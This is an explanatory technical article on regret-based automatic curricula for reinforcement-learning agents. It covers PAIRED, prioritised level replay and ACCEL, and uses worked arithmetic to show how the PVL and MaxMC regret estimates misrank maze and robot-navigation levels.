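# Unreliable estimates of regret and learnability in automatic curricula for reinforcement learning

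## Why automatic curricula need a score, and why they estimate regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses or builds the agent's training tasks and revises the choice as the agent improves. Researchers use automatic curricula because agents often master their training tasks but fail on slightly different ones, and because nobody can list every variation that a robot or a game-playing program will meet. Since 2020, many of these curricula have ranked tasks by regret, the gap between the best possible result on a task and the agent's own. Regret can seldom be computed, so the curricula use estimates of it.

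### A maze as the running example

Picture a square grid with a start, a goal and walls on some of the tiles. The agent sees only a small patch around itself. It turns and steps until it reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or until time runs out, which earns nothing. One attempt is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. (Many systems also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step; the example leaves this out.)

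The agent's policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns what the agent has seen into a probability for each action. The agent samples its actions from these probabilities, so the same policy may solve a maze on one attempt and fail to reach the goal on the next. The success rate p is the probability that the current policy solves a given maze. With a reward of 1 at the goal, p is also the expected return.

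Most training methods in this field add a second network, the critic, which predicts the return that the agent will get from its current situation. The difference between the actual return and this prediction is usually used to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than average (Jiang, 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*). In the maze, an output of 0.7 means that the critic predicts a 70% chance of the agent reaching the goal from its current position. Several of the scores that curricula use are calculated directly from the critic's predictions, so errors in the predictions also affect the scores.

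A level is one concrete task, here a single maze layout. In a driving simulator, it would be one track. The student is the agent that trains on the levels, and the curriculum generator selects, edits or builds them.

### Random levels and impossible levels

The simplest curriculum is domain randomisation, which repeatedly draws a level at random, lets the student play it, and updates the policy. The draw does not depend on the student. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats this as the special case where the teacher assigns every level the same utility.

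Training on random levels can work well when the environment is simple, but it works less well when useful levels are rare. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used mazes with 169 free tiles and up to 50 walls. There are more than 10^40 ways to place 50 walls on such a grid, and very few of them form long corridors. Students trained on random layouts solved none of their trials in two hand-designed corridor mazes used as tests.

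To do better than chance, a generator has to choose some levels over others, so it needs a score for each level. A score based on difficulty can select impossible levels. It favours the levels on which the student's return is lowest, so that the student learns to cope with the worst, but the lowest return in the maze is 0, and the surest way to produce it is to wall off the goal. The student then never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated hopping robot whose joints an adversary could push. They capped the strength of the pushes and raised the cap over 300 training iterations. Once the pushes could reach full strength, an adversary that minimised the robot's return kept that return at zero for the rest of training.

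### Regret as the remedy

Regret subtracts what the student gets from what anyone could get:

Regret(π, θ) = (best return achievable on level θ) − (expected return of policy π on θ)

On a solvable maze the best return is 1, so regret is 1 − p. On a maze with an unreachable goal, the best return and the agent's return are both 0, so regret is 0. The invented numbers below show how the two rankings differ.

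| Level | Best return | Student's expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Long maze, never yet solved | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that looks for low return cannot distinguish the last two rows, but regret separates them completely. Regret is highest at solvable levels that the student always fails, including some that may be far beyond it, rather than at levels of middling difficulty. Dennis and colleagues answer that a bonus for speed corrects this. Their mazes gave a reward of 1 − 0.9·M/T for reaching the goal at step M out of T. With T = 250, a 25-step solution earns 0.91 and a 200-step solution earns 0.28, so if the student can solve neither maze, the one with the shorter solution has higher regret. With a flat reward of 1, all solvable mazes that the student always fails would have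 the same regret.

In decision theory, Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. Dennis and colleagues use small payoff tables to compare this "minimax regret" rule with alternatives. In one table, policy A earns 0 in both of two environments, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximizing the worst payoff selects A, which gives up 100 points in the first environment to avoid losing 1 in the second. Minimax regret selects B, whose worst regret is 1, compared with 100 for A. Maximizing the average payoff fails in another table, where one policy earns a safe 75 in each of five environments and five others each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. It selects a risky policy because those average 80, though each of them fails in one environment. Minimax regret selects the safe policy, whose worst regret is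 25.

### The game and its guarantee

Dennis and colleagues called the general problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, and the curriculum generator sets them to suit the student. With regret as the score, this becomes a game between two players. The student picks a policy, the generator picks levels, and the generator's gain is the student's regret:

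min over π, max over θ, of Regret(π, θ)

The best achievable return on a level does not depend on the student, so a student that raises its return lowers its regret by the same amount. A teacher rewarded for the student's regret therefore loses whatever the student gains.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues proved that at an equilibrium of this game, the student follows a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. They also proved that, under further conditions, such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

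Under two assumptions, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds on every solvable level. Let C be the gap between the worst return that counts as success and the best return that counts as failure. The first assumption is that returns vary by less than C among successes, and by less than C among failures. The second is that some single policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is below C on every level, because its return and the best possible return are either both successes or both failures. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

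The success guarantee depends on each of these suppositions. A flat reward of 1 meets the condition on returns because every success earns the same return. The speed bonus violates it, because returns for success range from 0.1 to nearly 1, while the gap between the lowest success and failure is only 0.1. So the bonus that steers regret towards easy unsolved mazes also takes those mazes outside the guarantee. There may also be no single policy that succeeds in every maze. If two mazes look identical from the start but need opposite turns, and the time limit allows only one try, no policy can reliably solve both.

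Reaching an equilibrium is harder still. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the learning problem keeps changing for the student, because the student's experience depends on the curriculum and the curriculum depends on the student's behaviour. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider convergence unlikely when both players are neural networks. They offer a variant that provably converges to a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a little by a small step. The variant keeps a fixed, finite set of levels, learns only the probability of drawing each one, and adds a term that keeps those probabilities spread out. In their experiments, they relaxed some of the assumptions because that improved performance.

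*SPADE* (2026) uses the same game outside mazes, between a reasoning agent and a learned environment designer. It proves that regret is zero in every environment at any pure equilibrium. This proof also assumes conditions that guarantee one policy is optimal in every environment.

### Why nobody has the exact number

All of this assumes that the generator has access to true regret. One can measure the student's average return by letting it play a level many times, but regret also depends on the return of the best policy for that level. In a small maze, a path-finding algorithm can supply that return, so one can compute the exact regret, called oracle regret, and check estimates against it. For a racing track or a walking robot, there is usually no such shortcut. Finding the best return means solving a separate reinforcement-learning problem for each of the many thousands of levels a curriculum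 may consider, and a method that could do this with little computation would make the curriculum mostly unnecessary.

Systems therefore estimate regret. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with the game, trains a second agent and takes the difference between the two agents' returns. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which results exceed the critic's prediction, and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction with the highest return so far on the level.

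The guarantee weakens as the error in the score grows. If the score is within ε of the true regret on every level for the current student, the level with the highest score has a regret within 2ε of the true maximum. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is then within 2ε of the best attainable. In the maze, where regret lies between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.5 makes the guarantee meaningless. The bound depends on the largest error on any level the generator could choose, and a score that is accurate on average over random mazes may still be badly wrong on a few unusual ones.

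### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) leaves the building of levels to chance and puts the score to work in choosing which to repeat. In the original version, which Jiang sets out in detail, each round goes as follows:

1. Decide by a weighted coin toss whether to draw a new random level or to replay one from a store.
2. Let the student play the level and learn from the episode.
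3. Score the level by the size of the critic's errors during that episode.
4. Save the level with its score. If the store is full, a new level with a higher score replaces the stored level least likely to come up for replay.

The curriculum replays high-scoring levels more often. A second term in the replay probabilities favours levels that the student has not visited recently, because their scores were computed for an older version of the student.

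Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that this procedure fits the regret game only loosely, because the student also learns from levels that no one has selected. If a fraction q of the episodes are replays and returns span a range B, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the optimum by up to 2B(1 − q). For the maze, with B = 1 and half the episodes replayed, this bound is 1, the full range of returns, so it rules out nothing. Their robust PLR makes two changes. It scores levels by an estimate of regret, and it has the student play new random levels only for scoring, without updating the policy. The excess term then vanishes, provided that the scores equal true regret.

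Robust PLR outperformed ordinary PLR while training on less data. In mazes, it did better after the same number of updates. In a car-racing simulator, it did better on 20 copies of Formula One tracks with half as many updates. The scores in these experiments were estimates of regret, so the results support the procedure more than they support the theorem behind it.

Replay can only repeat what random drawing has turned up. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) presented in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds a search. It proceeds like robust PLR, with an extra step after each replay:

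1. Train the student on a stored level.
2. Make a few small random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal.
3. Let the student play the edited level without learning from it, and estimate its regret.
4. Store the edited level if the estimate is high enough.

ACCEL started from empty rooms and built up mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods produced. Its students succeeded in nearly all attempts on held-out mazes, compared with less than 80% for robust PLR, using an average that leaves out the extremes.

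The method assumes that regret varies smoothly, so that a slightly edited level has nearly the same regret as its parent. This assumption can fail in mazes, where adding one wall can cut off the goal and reduce regret from near 1 to 0. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) study another kind of jump in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, using mazes that contain a door and a key. In most random layouts the student can walk around the locked door and ignore the key, but in a small minority the door blocks the only route and the task is much harder.

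### Generators that learn, and two ways for a score to fail

A learned generator is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, with the score as its reward. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, it places the start, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one per step, and receives a single score after the level has been played. It is hard to work out which placements contributed to that score, and Mead and colleagues name this as the main reason replay has generally outperformed learned generators. They also find that replay fails in larger environments, where random sampling hardly ever produces useful levels, though a learned generator could in principle learn to produce them.

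Researchers have also proposed ranking levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level, so it is highest for levels the student solves half the time and zero for levels it always or never solves.

Any score can harm a curriculum in two ways. One is misranking, where the score orders levels badly. For example, a critic that lags behind the student may rank an easy maze above an instructive one, which wastes some training time. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for the field and gives examples of misranking, such as overrating tasks on which the agent did poorly through bad luck. With random levels and replay, the damage is limited because the curriculum can only choose among randomly generated levels. At worst, the score carries no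 information about regret, and replay becomes something like domain randomisation with repeats.

The other failure is exploitation, in which the generator searches for high scores and finds levels where the score is wrong. Suppose that the critic overrates mazes with the goal in plain view behind a wall, and that the score rises with the critic's output. Such mazes may be too rare among random layouts to affect any average. But a learned generator that happens to produce one gets a high reward and produces more, until these mazes fill the curriculum. ACCEL falls between the two cases because its repeated editing and selection is also a search for high scores, but in small steps.

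Jiang and colleagues report something close to exploitation in car racing. PAIRED's generator drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent better than the student. The generator kept receiving reward for the difference between the two agents, while the student ended up driving poorly even on easy tracks.

The results of Mead and colleagues are harder to classify. PVL and MaxMC had worked well in replay but performed poorly when a learned generator maximised them directly. Either exploitation or misranking would produce that pattern. Mead and colleagues favour a form of misranking in which both scores tend to be low on the hardest levels, because the student rarely does better than expected there and may never achieve a high return. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring oracle regret on both random levels and the levels that the generator builds. Misranking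 makes the score a poor guide even on random levels, whereas under exploitation the score may look sound there, and the gap between score and true regret widens as the generator trains.

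## Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo: what the two standard scores compute

PVL and MaxMC both compare the student's results with the critic's predictions. Much of their misranking follows from the formulas themselves and can be found with simple arithmetic. Both scores replaced an earlier one that was never meant to estimate regret.

### The absolute value loss

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) wanted PLR to replay levels with high learning potential, meaning levels the student would gain from playing again. They took large critic errors as a sign of this potential. On levels at the edge of the student's ability, some attempts succeed and others fail, and the mix changes as the student improves, so the critic's predictions are often wrong. On levels far beyond the student's ability, every attempt fails, so the critic learns to predict failure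 and its errors become small. A curriculum that favors levels with large critic errors should therefore keep up with the student's ability. They called this the value correction hypothesis.

The building block is the temporal-difference error (TD error). The critic makes a prediction at every step, and one step later it makes another with slightly more information. The TD error is the change between the two, plus any reward received on the way:

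δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, V(t) is the critic's prediction, and γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that shrinks later rewards. A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted. V is 0 after the last step because no reward is left to predict.

A single TD error mostly compares one prediction with another, so it is unreliable when the critic is. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used to train simulated walking robots, also adds the TD errors of later steps, with shrinking weights:

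A(t) = δ(t) + (γλ)·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, A(t) is just the first TD error. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and A(t) is the return from step t onwards minus V(t). Schulman and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing λ. Low values give steadier estimates but carry over the critic's errors, while λ = 1 gives policy updates that are correct on average however bad the critic is, but vary widely between episodes.

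The original PLR score is the average size of A(t) over an episode, also called the L1 value loss:

L1 value loss = average over steps of |A(t)|

Taking the absolute value stops errors of opposite sign from cancelling. It also assumes that a result well below the prediction is as useful for learning as one well above it.

The score worked well in Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. Students trained on 200 levels per game and then played new ones. With PLR, their returns on the new levels were on average 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the games. Other scores, including the one-step TD error and several measures of the student's uncertainty about its next action, helped in some games but had no effect or did harm in others. In a single training run on each of two sets of mazes with known difficulty,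 PLR moved from easier to harder levels, as the hypothesis predicts, although in one set the shift began only after about 4,000 updates.

### The switch to estimates of regret

When Jiang and colleagues connected PLR to the regret game in 2021, they needed a score closer to regret. The L1 value loss does not generally correspond to it. They thought it might train the critic quickly but could, over a long run, push the student towards policies with highly variable results. They proposed two replacements:

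PVL = average over steps of max(A(t), 0)

MaxMC = average over steps of (R_max − V(t))

R_max is the highest return the student has had on the level so far. The second formula suits tasks that give a single reward at the end. When rewards arrive throughout an episode, R_max includes all of them, but V(t) late in the episode covers only those still to come, so for these tasks Jiang and colleagues used only the value predicted at the start.

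"Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" calls PVL "highly biased" because it measures results against what the current policy achieves, and that policy may be far from the best. The paper also notes that ignoring negative errors makes the choice of levels optimistic. MaxMC is meant to reduce the bias by using R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on the level so far. The paper says the estimate then no longer depends on the current policy, but this is true only of R_max. The critic's prediction still depends on the policy, as it should, since regret does too. R_max may also be well below what a better player would achieve, because it records only the student's own past results.

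Their main experiments used MaxMC in mazes and PVL in car racing. For the mazes, they chose the score and other settings by how well students performed on three validation mazes, with three training runs per setting. This favors the score that trains better students, which is not necessarily the one closer to regret.

### One episode by hand

Suppose a student reaches the goal in three steps and earns a reward of 1, with no discounting (γ = 1), and the critic's predictions along the way are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4.

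| Step | V(t) | Reward | δ(t) | A(t) at λ = 1 | A(t) at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At step 2, for example, the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.4 without any reward, so the TD error is −0.3. At λ = 1, A(2) is the sum of this error and the later error of 0.6, or 0.3, which equals the return of 1 minus the prediction of 0.7.

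At λ = 1 all three values of A(t) are positive, so the L1 value loss and PVL are both 0.47. MaxMC is also 0.47, because the student has now solved the level and R_max is 1. If the student instead fails after the same three predictions, A(t) becomes −0.5, −0.7 and −0.4, the L1 value loss is 0.53, and PVL is 0. MaxMC is still 0.47 if the student has solved the level before, and −0.53 if it has not.

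PVL and MaxMC agree on successful episodes but differ on failed ones. Jiang and colleagues describe PVL as the gap between the highest achieved return and the predicted return within an episode. This description fits successful episodes, but PVL is zero on failed ones, when the student may have the most to learn.

The 2021 maze experiments used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.995. These values have little effect in a three-step episode but matter in a long one. Fifty steps before the goal, the TD error from reaching it has a weight of only about 6%, so A(t) mostly reflects changes in the critic's predictions. If the critic's output stays constant until the goal and γ is 1, a 100-step success has about a quarter of the PVL of a 10-step success. PVL therefore tends to favour levels with short solutions, independently of how often the student solves them.

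MaxMC has a smaller problem of the same kind. *TRACED* (2025) defines R_max as an undiscounted return, whereas the critic predicts a discounted one. In a maze that gives a reward of 0.6 for a 100-step solution, a student that always takes the best route has no regret. With γ = 0.995 and a perfect critic, MaxMC still scores this maze at about 0.13.

### Four levels and two critics

PLR usually weights each level by the rank of its score, not the score's size, using the formula (1/rank)^(1/β). The maze experiments set β to 0.3, so the second-ranked level got about a tenth of the weight of the first, before PLR added its term for levels not visited recently. Errors near the top of the ranking can therefore change the weights a lot.

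The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the cited papers. It assumes a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, γ = λ = 1, and a critic whose output stays at v throughout an episode. On a success, A(t) is 1 − v at every step. On a failure it is −v, which PVL counts as zero. With a success rate of p, this gives:

Expected PVL = p(1 − v)

If the critic is accurate, v equals p, so expected PVL is p(1 − p). This equals learnability, whereas regret is 1 − p. Expected PVL has the extra factor p because PVL counts the gap only on attempts that succeed.

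The L1 value loss also counts failures, and its expected value is p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v. With an accurate critic, positive and negative errors balance and this becomes 2p(1 − p), twice PVL, so under these assumptions the two scores rank levels in the same order. Both measure how widely the student's results vary around their average, not how far they fall below the best possible result.

MaxMC is 1 − v once the student has solved the level and −v until then. With an accurate critic, the first of these is 1 − p, the true regret. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so on average:

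Expected MaxMC after n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n − v

The table compares an accurate critic with one that outputs 0.5 on every level. The MaxMC columns give the average score after five attempts by an unchanged student.

| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate critic | MaxMC, accurate critic | PVL, critic at 0.5 | MaxMC, critic at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
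| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.18 | 0.025 | −0.27 |
| 0 (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

Even with an accurate critic, both scores rank the level with a success rate of 0.5 highest, although the level the student solves one time in twenty has nearly twice the regret. PVL rates that hard level no higher than the nearly mastered one. MaxMC would eventually correct the order, but the hard level's average score overtakes the middle level's only after 16 attempts.

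With the critic at 0.5, both scores rank the levels by success rate, so the nearly mastered level comes first even though it has the lowest regret of the three solvable levels. Any constant critic value below 1 gives the same order. More attempts help little, because MaxMC then approaches 0.5 on every solvable level, which separates them from the impossible one but not from each other. The L1 value loss does worse still with this critic, giving all four levels, including the impossible one, a score of 0.5.

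No real critic is this uninformative, but a student that sees only a small patch of the maze cannot tell at the start whether the level is easy or hard, so a sensible prediction is close to the average over both. Suppose the critic captures half of the difference between levels, so that it outputs 0.725 where the true success rate is 0.95 and 0.275 where it is 0.05. PVL then peaks at a success rate of 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the critic captures a third of the difference or less, PVL keeps rising up to a success rate of 1. A fairly ordinary loss of accuracy is therefore enough to move the curriculum towards levels that the student has nearly mastered.

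Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report in *No Regrets* that such scores correlate with success rate in a robot-navigation task, and suspect that the critic's poor predictions are the cause.

*PACE* (2026) makes a related criticism that scores based on GAE inherit the critic's errors. It adds that Monte Carlo scores avoid this bias by using complete returns, but have high variance and need more computation. MaxMC removes only part of the bias, because it takes R_max from complete returns but still subtracts the critic's prediction. A prediction that is 0.2 too low therefore raises the score by 0.2. One variant, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), subtracts an estimate of the student's latest return instead of the critic's prediction.

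### Why low scores for impossible levels favour solved ones

Regret is zero on an impossible level, so a good score should be low there. Neither PVL nor MaxMC tests whether a level is solvable, but Mead and colleagues observe that both are generally low on impossible levels because they tend to rise with the student's returns. They argue that in practice this link to returns also biases the scores towards levels that the student already solves with high probability.

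In the four-level example, the factor p in PVL gives the impossible level, where p is 0, a score of 0, but it also cuts the score of the level where p is 0.05 by 95%. A solvable level that the student has never solved has a regret of 1, but the student's episodes there look just like episodes on an impossible level. A score that uses only those episodes cannot distinguish the two. PVL and MaxMC give both a low score, so they miss the levels with the highest regret.

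This argument explains the neglect of hard levels better than it explains a preference for mastered ones. With an accurate critic, PVL is highest at a success rate of one half, and the factor 1 − v lowers the score of mastered levels. For a nearly mastered level to score highest, the critic must also underestimate how well the student does on it, either because its predictions lag behind the student's progress or because it cannot distinguish the levels.

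The way PLR stores levels can make the neglect worse. MaxMC needs repeated attempts to find a good R_max, but the student can replay a new random level only if the level first scores high enough to enter the store. In the 2021 maze experiments, the student collected experience in blocks of 256 steps and an attempt could last 250, so a student that failed had time for only one full attempt per block. On a level with a success rate of 0.05, that attempt fails 19 times out of 20, which makes the MaxMC score negative. Once the store is full of levels with positive scores, PLR discards the new level, and the student never makes the further attempts that might have revealed the level's regret. If the one attempt succeeds, an accurate critic gives the level a score of 0.95 and PLR is likely to keep it, so MaxMC can find hard levels but depends on early luck.

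### Chance outcomes and return dispersion

Chance can also raise a value loss on levels where the student has little left to learn. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a long corridor, with the goal out of sight at one end or the other. Even if the agent has a perfect strategy for checking both ends, neither it nor its critic can predict which end holds the goal, so the critic's value estimate can still differ from the return.

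Suppose the agent always checks the left end first, earning 0.9 if the goal is there and 0.7 if it has to turn back. If both cases are equally common, the best prediction at the start is 0.8. At λ = 1, the absolute error at the start is then 0.1 in both corridors, and training cannot remove it while the agent keeps this strategy. PVL counts this error only when the goal is on the left, because only then does the return exceed the prediction.

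Korshunova and colleagues proposed measuring, without a critic, how much the student's returns vary when it plays the same level several times. They tested the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average return) over 12 episodes per level. In each corridor the goal stays in place, so this agent gets the same return every time and the variation is zero.

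With a single reward of 1 for success, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which ranks levels exactly as learnability does. The coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which grows as successes become rarer, and Korshunova and colleagues set it to zero when there are no successes. On the four levels above, it would be 0.23, 1, 4.4 and 0, which ranks them in the same order as true regret. But this holds only with exact success rates. In 12 episodes, a student with a success rate of 0.05 on the hard level has a 54% chance of never succeeding, in which case that level scores zero, like the impossible one.

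In the six Procgen games that give a single reward for completing a level, the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation did at least as well as the L1 value loss, but neither improved on it across all 16 games. In one game, extra rewards for destroying objects may have inflated the variation and made the scores uninformative. In another, the coefficient of variation did especially badly, possibly because it selected levels that were too hard from the start. Choosing the better of the two measures for each game gave a marked improvement, but Korshunova and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results, and each method had only three training runs per game. The 12 scoring episodes also add many environment steps from which the student does not learn.

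Dispersion doesn't help either when the reward is random. Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the student does. No policy can average more than 0.5, so regret is zero. With an accurate critic, PVL is 0.25, and MaxMC is 0.5 after the first reward of 1. The standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for returns between 0 and 1. A curriculum using any of these three scores would keep returning the student to a level where it has nothing to learn.

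In the same experiments, PVL tended to do worse in Procgen than the L1 value loss it had replaced. Setting λ to 1, so that the scores compare each of the critic's predictions with the full return that followed, makes them easiest to interpret but is apparently a poor choice for training. With this setting, the L1 value loss gave worse results than uniform sampling in most games, though Korshunova and colleagues ran that test only once. They attribute the poor results to the high variance of single returns.

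They also suggest a different reason why PLR works. The training algorithm uses A(t) to update the policy, so levels with large values of A(t) tend to cause larger changes to the student's network, which may speed up training and help the student on new levels. If so, the L1 value loss could be useful without being a good measure of learning potential or regret. They did not test this, but *PACE* later based a score on a similar quantity, the change in the policy's parameters.

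## The 2024 test of both scores in a robot navigation task

If the critic is poor, both scores should be biased towards levels that the student has nearly mastered. In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues computed the scores for a trained student on 2,500 levels and found this bias. They were trying to explain why PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation at training four simulated robots to reach their goals on a shared map.

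### JaxNav and the measurement

JaxNav, the simulator they built, places square robots half a metre wide on an 11-by-11-metre map, where walls can fill up to 60% of the space. Ten times a second, a robot's policy receives distance readings from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 6 metres, along with the robot's speed and the direction of the goal, but not the map. The policy then outputs target forward and turning speeds. The robot's speed changes only gradually, so tight corners, as well as long routes, can make a level hard. The levels that students solved only some of the time tended to involve a lot of turning rather than long routes.

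The robot earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. Smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and penalise lost time and driving within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.

The measurement used a single robot and a single student from the best training run with PLR and MaxMC. The student first played random levels over 5,000 time steps, which gave a success rate for each level. Rutherford and colleagues then picked 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. The student played these again for 512 steps, the length of a block of experience in training, on 10 parallel workers. The researchers averaged the results for each level and plotted the scores against the success rate.

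Students solve most random levels either almost always or almost never, so a random sample would have included few levels with intermediate success rates. The even spread avoids this, but it also means the results come from a balanced set of levels, not the mix that occurs in PLR training.

The table gives the correlation coefficients. A value of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

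| Score | Correlation with success rate | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| PVL | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| L1 value loss | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The paper calls the MaxMC correlation "slight", but 0.61 is larger than that word suggests. Rutherford and colleagues make a stronger claim on their project page, where they say that both scores are highest on levels the student solves perfectly.

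The researchers found no correlation between MaxMC and learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much between levels with the same success rate that mastered levels often scored as high as learnable ones. They judged both relationships from the shape of the plots and give no coefficients for them. The coefficients in the table measure correlation with success rate, so they don't show how either score relates to learnability. When levels are spread evenly across success rates, learnability rises and falls symmetrically around a success rate of one half, so its correlation with success rate is about zero. A score could therefore correlate with success rate at 0.51 whether or not it is related to learnability.

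### From success rate to regret

The abstract of the conference paper concludes that the scores correlate with success rate and not with regret. The experiment did not measure regret, so this conclusion depends on regret being 1 − p on a solvable level, where p is the success rate. That holds if only success and failure count. The scores' correlations with regret would then be negative, at −0.61 for MaxMC and −0.51 for PVL. On this set of levels, a curriculum using either score would do better to favor levels with low scores.

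Impossible levels complicate this step because their regret is 0, not 1. They can only be in the lowest bin, since the student solved every level in the other nine bins at least once. Even if every level in the lowest bin were impossible, regret would still have a correlation of about −0.5 with success rate across the set, so a score that rises steadily with success rate would still tend to fall as regret rises.

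The reward is a more serious complication, because a robot that always reaches its goal by a slow route has a success rate of 1 but still has some regret, since it could earn more. Using return in place of success rate changed the coefficients little, but regret also depends on the best achievable return on each level, which remained unknown.

In simple mazes, the optimal return can be calculated from the shortest path, so regret can be computed exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) uses this exact regret as its score. Rutherford and colleagues also trained students in such mazes, but they published score plots only for JaxNav. Comparing PVL and MaxMC with exact regret in the mazes would have directly tested the claim in their abstract.

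The later paper *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted learnability as its score because of this result. It describes the result as a poor correlation with learnability and does not mention regret, and this narrower description is closer to what the plots show.

### Is the critic to blame?

Rutherford and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is the critic, which has to evaluate a robot's situation from its immediate surroundings, but they did not measure the critic's errors.

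The simplified model from the previous section gives a rough check. The first three rows below are calculated from that model, not taken from the paper, and assume that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each entry is a correlation with success rate.

| Critic | PVL | MaxMC after 10 attempts | L1 value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Captures half of the difference between levels | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0 |
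| Outputs 0.5 on every level | 1 | 0.66 | none (constant score) |
| Measured in JaxNav | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The model uses average scores. In real data, luck in individual episodes adds noise and pulls the coefficients towards zero.

With an accurate critic, PVL would not correlate with success rate, and MaxMC would have a strong negative correlation with it. The measured correlations are clearly positive, which fits a poor critic much better than a good one. The formulas' link to high returns, which Mead and colleagues blame, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. How poor the critic must be depends on how many attempts are used to compute each MaxMC score. With 3 attempts instead of 10, even a critic that captures half of the difference between levels would produce a coefficient of 0.71. The near-zero correlation for the L1 value loss fits all three critics, so it is not evidence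 that this older score ranks levels any better.

Discounting may also contribute. If R_max is undiscounted, as in *TRACED*, discounting causes an error in MaxMC that is larger in JaxNav than in the mazes, because JaxNav's discount factor is 0.99. If a robot always reaches its goal by the best route in 100 steps, R_max is 4 (ignoring the smaller rewards), but even a perfect critic's predictions average only about 2.5 over the episode. MaxMC is then about 1.5 on a level with no regret, while the highest scores in the JaxNav plot are only around 3.

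*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* later provided direct evidence about the critic from a different environment, a set of simulated physics tasks. It reports that the critic's predictions ranked outcomes less accurately under PLR than under domain randomisation.

### What PLR and ACCEL kept in store

The plots describe one student, trained on levels chosen partly by their MaxMC scores. In a broader second analysis, Rutherford and colleagues recorded the success rate and learnability of the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored, and averaged these over all of training. They did this for three training runs per method. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

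| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The first and last rows come from sampling for learnability (SFL), the method Rutherford and colleagues proposed. SFL draws many random levels and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p).

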